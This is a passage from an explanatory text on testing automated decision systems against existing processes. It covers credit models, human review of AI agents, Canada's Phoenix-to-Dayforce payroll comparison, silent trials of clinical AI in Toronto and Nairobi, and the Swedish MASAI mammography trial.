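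A payslip can be checked on the day it is issued, but a lender testing a new credit model has to wait to see who repays, much as the homelessness researchers waited almost a year to see whom their list had correctly identified. Suppose the lender logs applications for three months and counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year. The last result arrives 15 months after the run begins, and adding staff won't make it arrive sooner.

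The run may also produce few defaults on which to judge the model. If the lender receives 3,000 applications, approves 1,500 and sees 2 percent of those borrowers default, it has 30 defaults. It will never learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid, including those the new model would have approved.

Missed first payments give an earlier warning, although some borrowers catch up and others default much later. The lender can also run two-year-old applications through the model, because it already knows how those loans turned out. This works only if the lender can recover each application as it stood at the time, and it tests the model under the economic conditions of two years ago rather than today's. The lender can then use a live run of a few months mainly to check whether the data arrive correctly and how often the model and the loan officers disagree.

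### Testing an agent together with its reviewers

Many organisations plan to have people check part of an AI agent's work. The error rate that matters is then the combined rate of the agent and its reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY).

The organisation first runs the agent on cases with known answers and splits the cases into two sets. It uses one set to find the cheapest rule for deciding which answers go to a person while still meeting a chosen success rate. It then applies the rule unchanged to the other set, the *held-out* cases, which were not used to choose it. The agent qualifies under that rule only if the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the success rate, not just the average, reaches the target.

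The researchers tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used 375 cases to choose the rules and 375 to test them. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and the rule accepted answers above a certain confidence and sent the others to a clinician. The combined success rate is

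(share accepted × agent's accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

For Claude Sonnet 5, this comes to 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 85.6 percent. The lower limit was 82.6 percent, 6.6 points above the target of 76 percent.

Without human review, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first set, at 72.5 and 72.8 percent. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases, compared with 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2 percent with very little review but did not qualify, because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5 percent.

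The experiment also shows how much luck can affect the results when a rule is chosen and judged on the same cases. When the researchers aimed five percentage points above each target on the first set of cases, 95 percent of the chosen rules qualified on the second set. Without that margin, only 46 percent did.

The weakest number in the formula is the reviewers' 90 percent accuracy, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed and did not measure. They report that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7 percent of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna would need reviewers who were right 89 percent of the time, just below the assumed figure. A parallel run can supply part of the missing evidence, because the clerks decide every case anyway and the office can measure their accuracy on the cases the agent would have passed to them. But checking an answer already on the screen is a different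 task, and the clerks may be worse at it.

Under READY, an organisation whose agent fails may not adjust the review rule and try again on the same held-out cases. Two runs on the same case count as one case, and cases from the same customer must stay together in the calculation. If the agent, its tools or the mix of work changes materially, the organisation must run the agent again and repeat the whole test.

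The method still needs many cases to show that errors are rare. Even if a system handled all 375 held-out cases perfectly, the result would support a success rate of only about 99.2 percent (1 minus 3/375), which is far too low for payroll. A random division of past cases also doesn't show what next winter's cases will look like, and Chatrath and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of work the sample represents.

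### A fixed period or a fixed amount of evidence

A rule can require a parallel run to last a certain time, as the four-quarter minimum for some bank models does, or to produce a certain amount of evidence. A fixed period is easy to budget for and easy for an outsider to check. If it is long enough, it also captures seasonal variation. But it doesn't account for case volume. Under the same three-month rule, an office with five cases a day handles about 300 and can rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, while one with 500 a day handles about 30,000 and can rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

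An evidence-based rule requires the same proof from both offices, but the large one could collect 3,000 clean cases in six working days, all from the same fortnight in May. The small one would need 600 days, and its managers would be tempted to count doubtful cases as clean. An outsider would also have to examine how the office defined an error and chose its cases, which is much harder than checking two dates.

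It seems best to require both. The office would continue the run for at least one full cycle of its work and until a single version of the candidate has handled the planned number of cases. Where outcomes are slow, it would also wait for them. It also needs a deadline for the decision, or a run that never gathers enough evidence could go on indefinitely. If the deadline arrives before there is enough evidence on the rare types of case, the office can switch the common types to the new system and leave the rest with the clerks.

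## Comparing the results and sorting the differences

By the end of a run, an office has two answers for every case and a list of the cases where the two differ. It still has to work out what caused each difference.

### From raw results to causes

The office first has to match the two sets of cases. The systems may number employees differently, or one may split a payment that the other makes in a single sum. A person who appears in only one set is also a discrepancy, but is easy to miss because software that joins two lists often drops unmatched rows. The order of the records can matter too. Before Public Services and Procurement Canada moved Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, to a new database, it cancelled one test cycle because the old and new databases sorted information differently, which caused large discrepancies.

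The office must also choose what to count, such as lines or whole payslips. If each payslip has 25 lines and 1 percent of all lines differ at random, about 22 percent of payslips contain at least one difference. Reporting "99 percent agreement" would then be correct for lines but badly misleading about how many employees' payslips differ.

The office next sets a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. It needs one because two correct programs may round at different steps. In the Phoenix database project, gross pay had to match within three cents on 99 percent of cheques, and net pay on 95 percent. The actual figures were 99.99 and 99.95 percent. Unexplained differences in net pay affected 19 cheques, or 0.0041 percent, against a limit of 0.01 percent. This standard is strict, and reasonable for software that should have given the same results as before. But because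 the limits are based on the number of cheques, an unexplained error of several thousand dollars counts the same as one of four cents. An office can also cap the largest single difference.

Totals can also hide differences. If one employee gets $500 too much and another $500 too little, the two payrolls add up to the same amount. The department's auditors found that the project's summary reports had let positive and negative differences offset each other in this way. This did not affect whether the project met its criteria, but it is safer to add up the differences without their signs.

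The office can then sort the remaining discrepancies by cause.

| Cause | Example | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Old error | The clerk missed a pay rise that was due on 1 March | Correct the employee's pay and look for the same mistake in earlier months |
| New error | The candidate ignores the premium for night shifts | Have the supplier repair it, then rerun the cases |
| Changed rule | The candidate already uses April's tax rates | Calculate both results under the same rule, then compare again |
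| Bad data | The transfer to the candidate lost an employee's start date | Correct the record and find out how many others have the same fault |
| Legitimate judgement | Two trained assessors could disagree about whether a claimant can cook a meal | Count it as an error for neither side, and measure how often two assessors disagree |

Differences caused by bad data lead to the most argument. If a data transfer gives the software the wrong start date, the employee gets the wrong pay even though, as the supplier will say, the software calculated correctly. If the office will use the same transfer at the cutover, these cases should count against the candidate until someone repairs the transfer.

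Reviewers can misuse the category of legitimate judgement by assigning to it any discrepancy they don't want to investigate. To check for this, the office can have two assessors decide such claims separately. If they agree on 93 percent, the office can't expect the candidate to agree with either of them much more often. If they agree on 99 percent but the candidate agrees with them on only 93 percent, legitimate judgement doesn't explain the additional disagreements.

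Adjudication goes faster when the office groups similar cases. Suppose that 26 of the 40 discrepancies in the March payroll concern night workers. The adjudicator can use the contract to settle the night premium rule once for all of them, but should still check that the premium accounts for the whole difference on each payslip, since there may be a second error. It also helps if the adjudicator doesn't know whether the clerks or the new system produced each answer, because people who have worked with the clerks for ten years may otherwise give them the benefit of the doubt.

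After the repairs, the office should rerun all the cases, including those that matched, because a repair can break something that used to work. It should also keep the detailed results. In the Phoenix project, the team found a coding error halfway through its last planned cycle, corrected it in a copy of the test environment and finished the test there. To save time and money, the team did not produce the detailed files for the last four stages of the corrected version. The auditors could therefore confirm the results of the version with the error, but could give no assurance about the corrected version, which the team recommended for actual use. Management later reported several successful pay periods on the new database.

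### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose an agency decides 2,000 benefit claims with a yes or no, and an expert panel then establishes the right answer to every claim. Few real agencies could afford this review.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 1,860 | 60 | 1,920 |
| Clerk wrong | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

The clerk and the candidate agree on 1,900 claims, or 95 percent. But they are both wrong on 40 of those, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer. The clerks are right 96 percent of the time and the candidate 95 percent. (The candidate's accuracy equals the agreement rate only by coincidence, because the number of claims that it alone got right happens to equal the number of shared errors.)

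Without the panel, the agency would adjudicate only the 100 discrepancies and find the clerks right in 60 and the candidate right in 40. If it assumed that all the matching answers were correct, it would put the clerks' accuracy at 98 percent and the candidate's at 97. The one-point gap would be correct, because a shared error counts equally against both, but each accuracy figure would be two points too high. An agency that only wants to know which process is better need only check the discrepancies, but one that wants to know how many claimants get a wrong decision has to check some of the matching cases too.

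If the agency checks 300 of the 1,900 matching claims at random, it can expect to find about six errors. Finding six would suggest a total of about 38 among all 1,900, although the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 80.

Shared errors are likely whenever both processes use the same records or follow the same mistaken instruction. During one stage of the Phoenix database test, the team found a fault in both databases. Because the results were similar and the team could explain the remaining variances, it went on to the next stage and left the fault to the staff who ran the live system. That was sensible for testing whether the move would change anyone's pay, but it would have been a poor way to check whether the pay was correct.

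### How a system can pass and still be worse

The candidate in this example is one percentage point less accurate than the clerks. The agency might accept that if the new system is much faster or cheaper. One way to decide is a *non-inferiority test*. Before the run, the agency fixes a margin, the largest loss of accuracy it will accept. If the margin is two percentage points, the candidate passes when the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its loss of accuracy is below two points.

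Because both processes handled the same claims, only the discrepancies affect the difference:

difference = (40 − 60) / 2,000 = −1.0 percentage point

standard error = √[60 + 40 − (60 − 40)²/2,000] / 2,000 ≈ 0.50 points

The interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −1.98 to −0.02 points. The candidate passes the non-inferiority test because the whole interval is above −2, but it is also significantly worse than the clerks, since the whole interval is below zero. Both findings can hold because the agency said it would tolerate a shortfall of less than 2 points. A manager who reports only that the system "met the non-inferiority criterion" leaves out that it did worse than the clerks, which the claimants would want to know.

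Both results are borderline. One more claim that only the clerk got right would have moved the lower end to −2.03, and the candidate would have failed. An exact test of the 60–40 split gives a probability of 5.7 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance. Treating the clerks' results and the candidate's as two separate samples, instead of pairing them by claim, would give an interval from −2.28 to +0.28 and reverse both findings. The agency should therefore choose both the method and the margin before the run. With 4,000 claims and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between −1.69 and −0.31, and both findings would be fairly secure.

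A two-point margin allows the number of wrong decisions to rise by half, because the clerks are wrong on only 4 percent of claims. At an agency with 100,000 claims a year, that is 2,000 more wrong decisions. The margin also treats all errors alike. If the candidate's extra mistakes are refusals and the clerks' mistakes are mostly overpayments, a one-point difference in accuracy greatly understates the harm. Claimants bear the errors while the managers who choose the margin benefit from the savings, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project approve it.

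### The AI autonomy coefficient

The *AI autonomy coefficient* is a proposed measure of how much of the work a system can do without people. In a parallel run, every disagreement counts as a case that needs a human, so the 100 disagreements among 2,000 claims in the example above give a coefficient of 0.95. The measure can reveal that a product sold as automatic depends heavily on human work.

The measure is a poor guide to where people are needed. In 40 of the 100 disagreements, the clerk would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The measure also counts the 40 shared errors as successes for automation, even though in each of them a claimant needed somebody to look again.

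The coefficient can also fall when the system improves. Suppose the supplier repairs the fault behind the shared errors, so that the candidate gets those 40 claims right while the clerks still get them wrong. The candidate's accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent, which is better than the clerks'. But disagreements rise from 100 to 140, and the coefficient drops to 0.93. It would be 1 if the candidate matched the clerks on every claim, including the ones they got wrong.

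After the cutover, an office can't use disagreement to select cases for human review, because a clerk would first have to decide every case. During the run, the coefficient still helps forecast how many cases someone will have to adjudicate. To estimate how much human work will remain after the cutover, the office needs the adjudicated results and a sample of the matching cases.

### Outcomes that the old process hides

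All of this assumes that an adjudicator can find the right answer, but the lender in the previous section never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem *selective labels* because the existing process determines which cases get a label, meaning a known outcome to check a prediction against.

That lender's loan officers approved 1,500 of 3,000 applications, and 30 of those borrowers defaulted. Suppose the new model would also have approved 1,500, but not quite the same ones.

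| | Officers approve | Officers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | 1,300 loans, 18 defaults | 200 applicants, outcome unknown |
| Model would refuse | 200 loans, 12 defaults | 1,300 applicants, outcome unknown |

The parallel run cannot show whether the model would have had fewer defaults than the officers. Of the loans the officers made, 6 percent of those the model would have refused went bad, compared with 1.4 percent of those it would have approved. But the model would have replaced the refused loans with 200 loans to people the officers turned away, and the run doesn't show how many of them would have defaulted. The officers had 30 defaults, 18 of them on loans the model would also have approved, so the model is better only if fewer than 12 of the 200 would have defaulted.

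Analysts often fill the gap by assuming that the refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same income and credit history. If an officer refused them for a reason that is not in the file, such as evasive answers in an interview, this assumption makes the model look better than it is.

Real outcomes are better but take some effort to get. The lender can find out from a credit bureau whether the refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, although those who found another lender may be the safer ones. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it can use the loans approved by lenient officers to estimate how applicants refused by strict ones would have repaid. It can also lend to a random few of the 200, but with 50 such loans and 3 defaults, the true default rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Once outcomes exist for both kinds of case,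 the lender can score the officers and the model against them, much as banks compare an old and a new model with actual results in parallel outcomes analysis.

Payroll has a milder form of the same problem. Employees who get too little usually complain, while those who get too much may not notice or may keep quiet. An office that learns about its errors from complaints will underestimate how often its old process overpays.

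### Canada's comparison of Dayforce with Phoenix

Canada's federal government has to compare its next pay system with a current one, Phoenix, that makes many errors. Phoenix has caused pay problems since its launch in 2016. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in the 2024–25 financial year (acting pay is for temporary work at a higher level). The government plans to replace Phoenix and more than 30 separate personnel systems with a commercial product called Dayforce.

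Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs Phoenix, gives a much more favourable figure. It told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that pay accuracy averaged 98.6 percent (*Evidence*, 2026). The two figures measure different things and need not conflict. If 1.4 percent of payments were wrong each fortnight and the errors fell on employees at random, about 31 percent of employees would have at least one error in a year.

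#### The first results

Shared Services Canada's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* (2024) describes the first large comparison, which was part of a study that finished testing in 2023. The team ran the pay of 2,371 employees at one department, Canadian Heritage, through Dayforce and compared the results with Phoenix's calculations. This produced 58,098 pay lines, each a single item such as a salary payment, a tax or a deduction. The two systems matched within one dollar on 52 percent of the lines.

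The team had expected another 6 percent to differ, mostly because it had not transferred some timesheets and older records. It investigated the remaining 42 percent, about 24,000 lines, and reported that it could explain every difference. Data problems, such as missing or misread records, accounted for 39 percent of the issues it investigated. Changes to Dayforce's settings resolved another 28 percent, so in those cases the new system had been set up wrongly. Because one issue can affect thousands of lines, these percentages don't show how many lines Dayforce or Phoenix got wrong.

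The low match rate is therefore not strong evidence against Dayforce. But finding an explanation for every difference is not strong evidence that Dayforce is accurate, because knowing the cause of an error does not make the pay correct. The supplier corrected the settings and used them in later tests, but the team did not repeat the parallel comparison with them. The comparison alone does not seem to support the report's conclusion that Dayforce "calculates accurate pay".

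The team deliberately used three sources so that it wouldn't treat any one as the truth. Dayforce's earnings calculations passed 95 percent of 117 test cases with complicated schedules and allowances. The team also compared the net pay of 95 employees with the online calculators of the Canadian and Quebec tax authorities, and 87 percent matched. It attributed the mismatches to new provincial tax rules that nobody had yet entered in Dayforce. These checks are small, but they can catch an error that Phoenix and Dayforce share.

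The one-dollar tolerance could also hide a large total error. If one line of every employee's fortnightly pay were off by 90 cents in the same direction, the results would still count as a perfect match, but the differences would total more than 9 million dollars a year for 400,000 employees. Besides counting matches, the government could check whether the small differences mostly go in the same direction.

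#### The backlog and the errors both systems can share

On 30 September 2025, the Canadian government centre that handles pay for 49 departments and agencies had 233,653 overdue pay transactions, affecting 133,619 employees. Two thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warns that errors may carry over into Dayforce if the government does not clear this backlog first.

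The backlog also weakens the comparison. Suppose an employee was promoted in January but nobody has processed the promotion, so Phoenix still pays the old salary. If the government copies the employee's record into Dayforce, the new system will calculate the same wrong amount, and the comparison will count a match. If someone updates the record only in Dayforce, the correct amount will appear as a discrepancy. Mistyped data have the same effect. In the transactions the auditors examined, about two thirds of the errors came from data entry and one third from delays.

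Dayforce's *Payroll Comparison*, the supplier's instructions for such tests, puts a review of employee data first because those data determine pay. Canada has concentrated its data cleaning on the organisations that will switch first. Between April and September 2025, the backlog fell by 61 percent at Shared Services Canada and 44 percent at Public Services and Procurement Canada, but only 21 percent elsewhere. This protects the first employees to move, but good results in their organisations may not carry over to departments with older and messier records. The auditors found that the government had not fully assessed how its priorities would affect those departments.

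The backlog has since shrunk. By the pay centre's count, reported in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), transactions more than a year old fell from 136,000 in late September 2025 to 92,000 in March 2026. The deputy minister, Arianne Reza, put them at 88,000 in May. The auditors counted about 155,000 in September because they included waiting time and transactions that the department leaves out, so the newer figures are not directly comparable with the 233,653.

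#### The current tests

The current round compares the two systems' results for the same employees and pay periods. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) says the first cycle began on 21 November 2025. That cycle was meant to set up the process, confirm that the data were ready and compare gross and net pay. A report was due by the end of March 2026, and a second cycle with more employees was to run from 20 April to 30 June.

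The government writes that this testing "helped confirm Dayforce calculates pay correctly", but gives no match rate or error count. Alex Benay, the official in charge, promised in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026) that staff would be able to see the accuracy of every test pay run online. The strategy's August 2026 update, a page of answers to employees' questions, dates the start of testing with real employee data to June 2026 but also contains no accuracy figures. The Canadian Heritage results, now more than three years old, therefore remain the most detailed public comparison of the two systems.

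Kim Steele, who leads the technical work, told the parliamentary committee that the government will eventually run the pay of all 400,000-plus employees through both systems. That would cover rare cases that a sample would miss. But at the Canadian Heritage rate of about 25 lines per employee, a single pay run would contain nearly 10 million lines, and if only 1 percent differed, staff would have almost 100,000 differences to explain. They will have to sort these by cause and determine the correct result for samples of them. If they assume Phoenix is correct, they may alter Dayforce to reproduce Phoenix's mistakes.

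#### A shorter schedule

The government originally planned to move about 100 departments and agencies to Dayforce in groups by 2034. In January 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada brought the end date forward to 31 March 2031. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is to go first, around July 2027, followed by Public Services and Procurement Canada and Shared Services Canada around December 2027.

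The department made the change partly to limit the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for years. Most of that cost comes from maintaining both systems, not from comparing their results. During the rollout, Phoenix will pay some departments and Dayforce will pay others, so the government needs both even when it calculates each person's pay only once. Reza told the committee that running both takes personnel staff, technical expertise and monitoring, and that the department was still working out the cost. The government spent $252.5 million on the current pay applications and their technical support in the 2025–26 financial year, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

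Finishing in 2031 also leaves about five years for delays instead of two, because the supplier's support for Phoenix could end as early as 2036. But the auditors warn that the earlier date may give the department less time to test and stabilise Dayforce, clear the backlog and train staff. These tasks also make the comparison informative. If they fall behind, the two systems may agree more often because both use the same uncorrected records.

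Reza said the department would extend the transition if the new system was not working or the risks were too high. In March 2026, Steele named accurate payroll results as one of the conditions for launch, but said the project had not yet set all its criteria. By then the first comparison cycle had been under way for more than three months.

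## Running a silent trial of clinical AI

A hospital that tests a predictive model may have to wait months, as a lender does, to find out whether a prediction was right, and its doctors' decisions affect the outcome. Some patients might also benefit from a warning that the trial keeps hidden.

### The Toronto kidney trial

Infants with hydronephrosis have one or two swollen kidneys because urine does not drain properly. Some recover on their own and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery, partly to spare infants such tests. In *The silent trial*, published in 2022,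 the team is unusually frank about what went wrong.

The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and held back a random fifth of them for testing. The model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on this test set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

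The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual, while separate researchers ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions. Later they looked up which children the surgeons had decided to operate on. On 523 scans from 150 children, the model's AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including 387 that were not. The AUROC's confidence interval had zero width, which suggests that nearly every scan got the same score.

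The team suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42 percent instead of 36. The images had also changed from processed JPEG files to PNG files, some of them unprocessed.

To test age and side, the researchers gave the model both as extra inputs and then set one or the other to zero. This barely helped. Preparing the new images the same way as the old ones did not solve the problem either. Then they saved the prepared images as JPEG files and loaded them again, and the AUROC jumped to about 0.85.

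| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged (sensitivity) | Unobstructed kidneys cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, images only | Held-out scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original, images only | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age set to zero | First silent trial | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
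| Side set to zero | First silent trial | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, with age and side | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, images only | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The original model apparently depended on features of the file format that were unrelated to the kidneys. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that the team could have saved time and resources by reviewing the differences between the two groups of patients before the silent trial. But a list of differences would not have identified the cause, because it would have included age and kidney side as well as file format, without showing which one mattered. Running the model on twenty fresh images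 would probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

The researchers had used the same scans to find the fault, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children. The AUROC stayed high, at 0.91 to 0.92.

Specificity was still just above 50 percent. The second trial included 636 scans of unobstructed kidneys and 75 of obstructed ones. At the images-only version's rates, the model would have flagged about 74 of the obstructed kidneys and 305 of the others, so about one flag in five would have been correct. The team had accepted this in advance by setting the threshold to catch at least 90 percent of obstructions, because it considered missing one particularly harmful.

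Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If a flagged infant has the next ultrasound as planned, a false alarm does little harm, and the hospital may be able to spare about half of the healthy infants some tests. If every flag leads to a catheter, the model could cause more invasive testing than it prevents, even with an AUROC of 0.92.

The sample was also smaller than 711 scans suggests, because many were repeat scans of the same child, which the researchers treated as independent. Only 28 of the 202 children counted as obstructed. The team sensibly checked the results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught the obstruction in all six scans of girls who had one, but even if those scans had come from six different girls, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 percent.

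### Surgeons as the standard

The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction. They acknowledge that the decision to operate can vary with the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changes in guidelines. If a surgeon operates on a kidney that would have recovered anyway, a model that predicted the operation is marked correct. If the model predicts an operation that takes place after the researchers have collected their data, the prediction counts as a false alarm. A perfect score would show that the model can predict what Toronto's surgeons do, which is useful but not quite the same as recognising the disease.

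This is a strong reason to keep such a trial silent. If surgeons operated because they had seen a high score, the operation would count as proof that the score was right. Acting on a score can also make it look wrong. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model that prompts early treatment, so that more high-risk patients survive. If engineers retrain the model on these patients, it may learn that such patients were never at high risk. Once doctors act on a model's output, a hospital can no longer easily compare that output with decisions the model hasn't influenced, so the silent trial may be the last opportunity to make the comparison.

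Some outcomes are missing altogether, as they were for the lender's refused applicants. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Confirming the disease requires an echocardiogram, which costs about twenty times as much and is done on far fewer patients. A silent trial can check the model on patients whom a doctor has already sent for an echocardiogram. But the model's main attraction is that it might find patients whom nobody suspected, and the trial has no echocardiogram results for them.

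### What other silent trials have measured

Most silent trials measure less than the Toronto team did. Researchers led by Adelaide University published a review of the field in *Nature Health* in February 2026. The preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which described a silent trial. The overwhelming majority reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients on site, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how people would use the tool or what patients thought of it.

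In Adelaide University's statement, the corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, criticised trials that used measures with no clinical value and others that reported only the bare minimum. Some specialties have had hardly any trials. As far as the developers of *STEP* know, their own trial is the only one of the 75 trials that tested a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides.

Measuring technical performance is still worthwhile, because it often gets worse in live use. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test with 5,882 appointments, the model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Better record-keeping may have made the predictions worse. The model's most important input was the recorded reason for the appointment, which staff had once left as "None Given" in 13 to 15 percent of cases. By the time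 the hospital acted on the predictions, that share had dropped to 5 or 6 percent.

The Toronto team assessed more than accuracy. It found that a user without training could get a prediction in less than a minute, and it surveyed 44 patients and families. The model was meant to predict whether a child would need surgery, and 77 percent of those surveyed said that knowing this was their top priority. But only 68 percent supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, and the team used the survey answers to decide what it needed to explain.

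The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group led by Melissa McCradden, wants this broader approach to become normal. It is writing guidance for silent trials because no formal guidelines exist. McCradden and colleagues want hospitals to use the silent period to check data security, choose the thresholds for each risk category, test how the tool fits into daily work, look for unfair results among local patients, and involve patients.

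McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. The Toronto trial supports this, since a change of file format broke the model. But if a mandate came before the guidance, a hospital could comply by reporting a single AUROC. It would also matter who judges the result. In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the clinical team decides whether the model is ready, and that team may have wanted it from the start.

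A mandate would be hardest on small hospitals. The Toronto team's requirements for a silent trial include enough patients, AI expertise and data storage, and even a large children's hospital had only 28 children with obstructions in its second silent trial. A hospital with a tenth of the patients might need years to see that many. Several hospitals could pool their cases, but a good average result might then hide a failure at one of them. It seems reasonable to require every hospital to do a short check that its data reach the model correctly, and to leave measuring rare outcomes to larger groups.

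### When clinicians see the output

A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians will act on the output, ignore it or trust it too much. In 2025, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, found a way to measure this and changed its rollout based on the results.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the signals from 30 January. The tool ran in shadow mode for the other half. Penda could then compare the share of visits that ended with a red signal unresolved. If clinicians were acting on the signals, that share should have been much lower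 among those who saw them.

At first it was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so the clinicians were mostly not using them. Staff who observed the clinics found that the extra load had slowed the system, so advice was arriving late. Some clinicians were also used to writing their notes after seeing the patient, who might already have collected the medicine by then.

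Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed at 40 percent in the shadow group.

Independent physicians who did not know which group a record came from found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with visible alerts. These figures cover the seven weeks after the first month. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent and could have been due to chance. Penda also adjusted the alerts during that month, so the later improvement cannot be attributed to coaching alone. But a fully silent trial would have produced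 the same alerts without showing that clinicians would disregard them.

The evidence that patients benefited is much weaker. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with visible alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60 percent of patients did not answer. The physicians judged written records, so the ratings may have been better partly because the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

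A silent trial can show how often a clinical tool gives harmful advice, but only visible use can show how much of that advice clinicians will accept. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of cases, but of the 115 recommendations that reviewers judged actively harmful, 67 appeared in the final record. In another 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes had disappeared completely by the final version.

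Over-reliance can also look like an improvement, because staff who defer to a system may work faster and agree with each other more. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches medical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They ran it silently on 884 notes for three months, then had 17 research staff review 20 notes, some with its help and some without. Its help cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. Agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

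They got more notes entirely right, but their accuracy in grading severity did not clearly change. Part of the increase in agreement may therefore have come from people accepting the same suggestion, whether or not it was correct. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that close agreement between a model and its users can reflect either sensible trust or too much of it. A hospital needs to know the correct answers to tell the two apart.

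### MASAI: a randomised trial of breast screening

To find out whether patients do better with the system, a hospital has to let it affect some patients' care and compare them with similar patients whose care it did not affect. The largest such trial in cancer screening is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish researchers wanted AI to replace some of the second readings, so they needed to know how radiologists would perform with fewer colleagues checking them and with AI marks on the image. A silent trial could not have shown this, though it could have counted the cancers that AI flagged and both radiologists missed.

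Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

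Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
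| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
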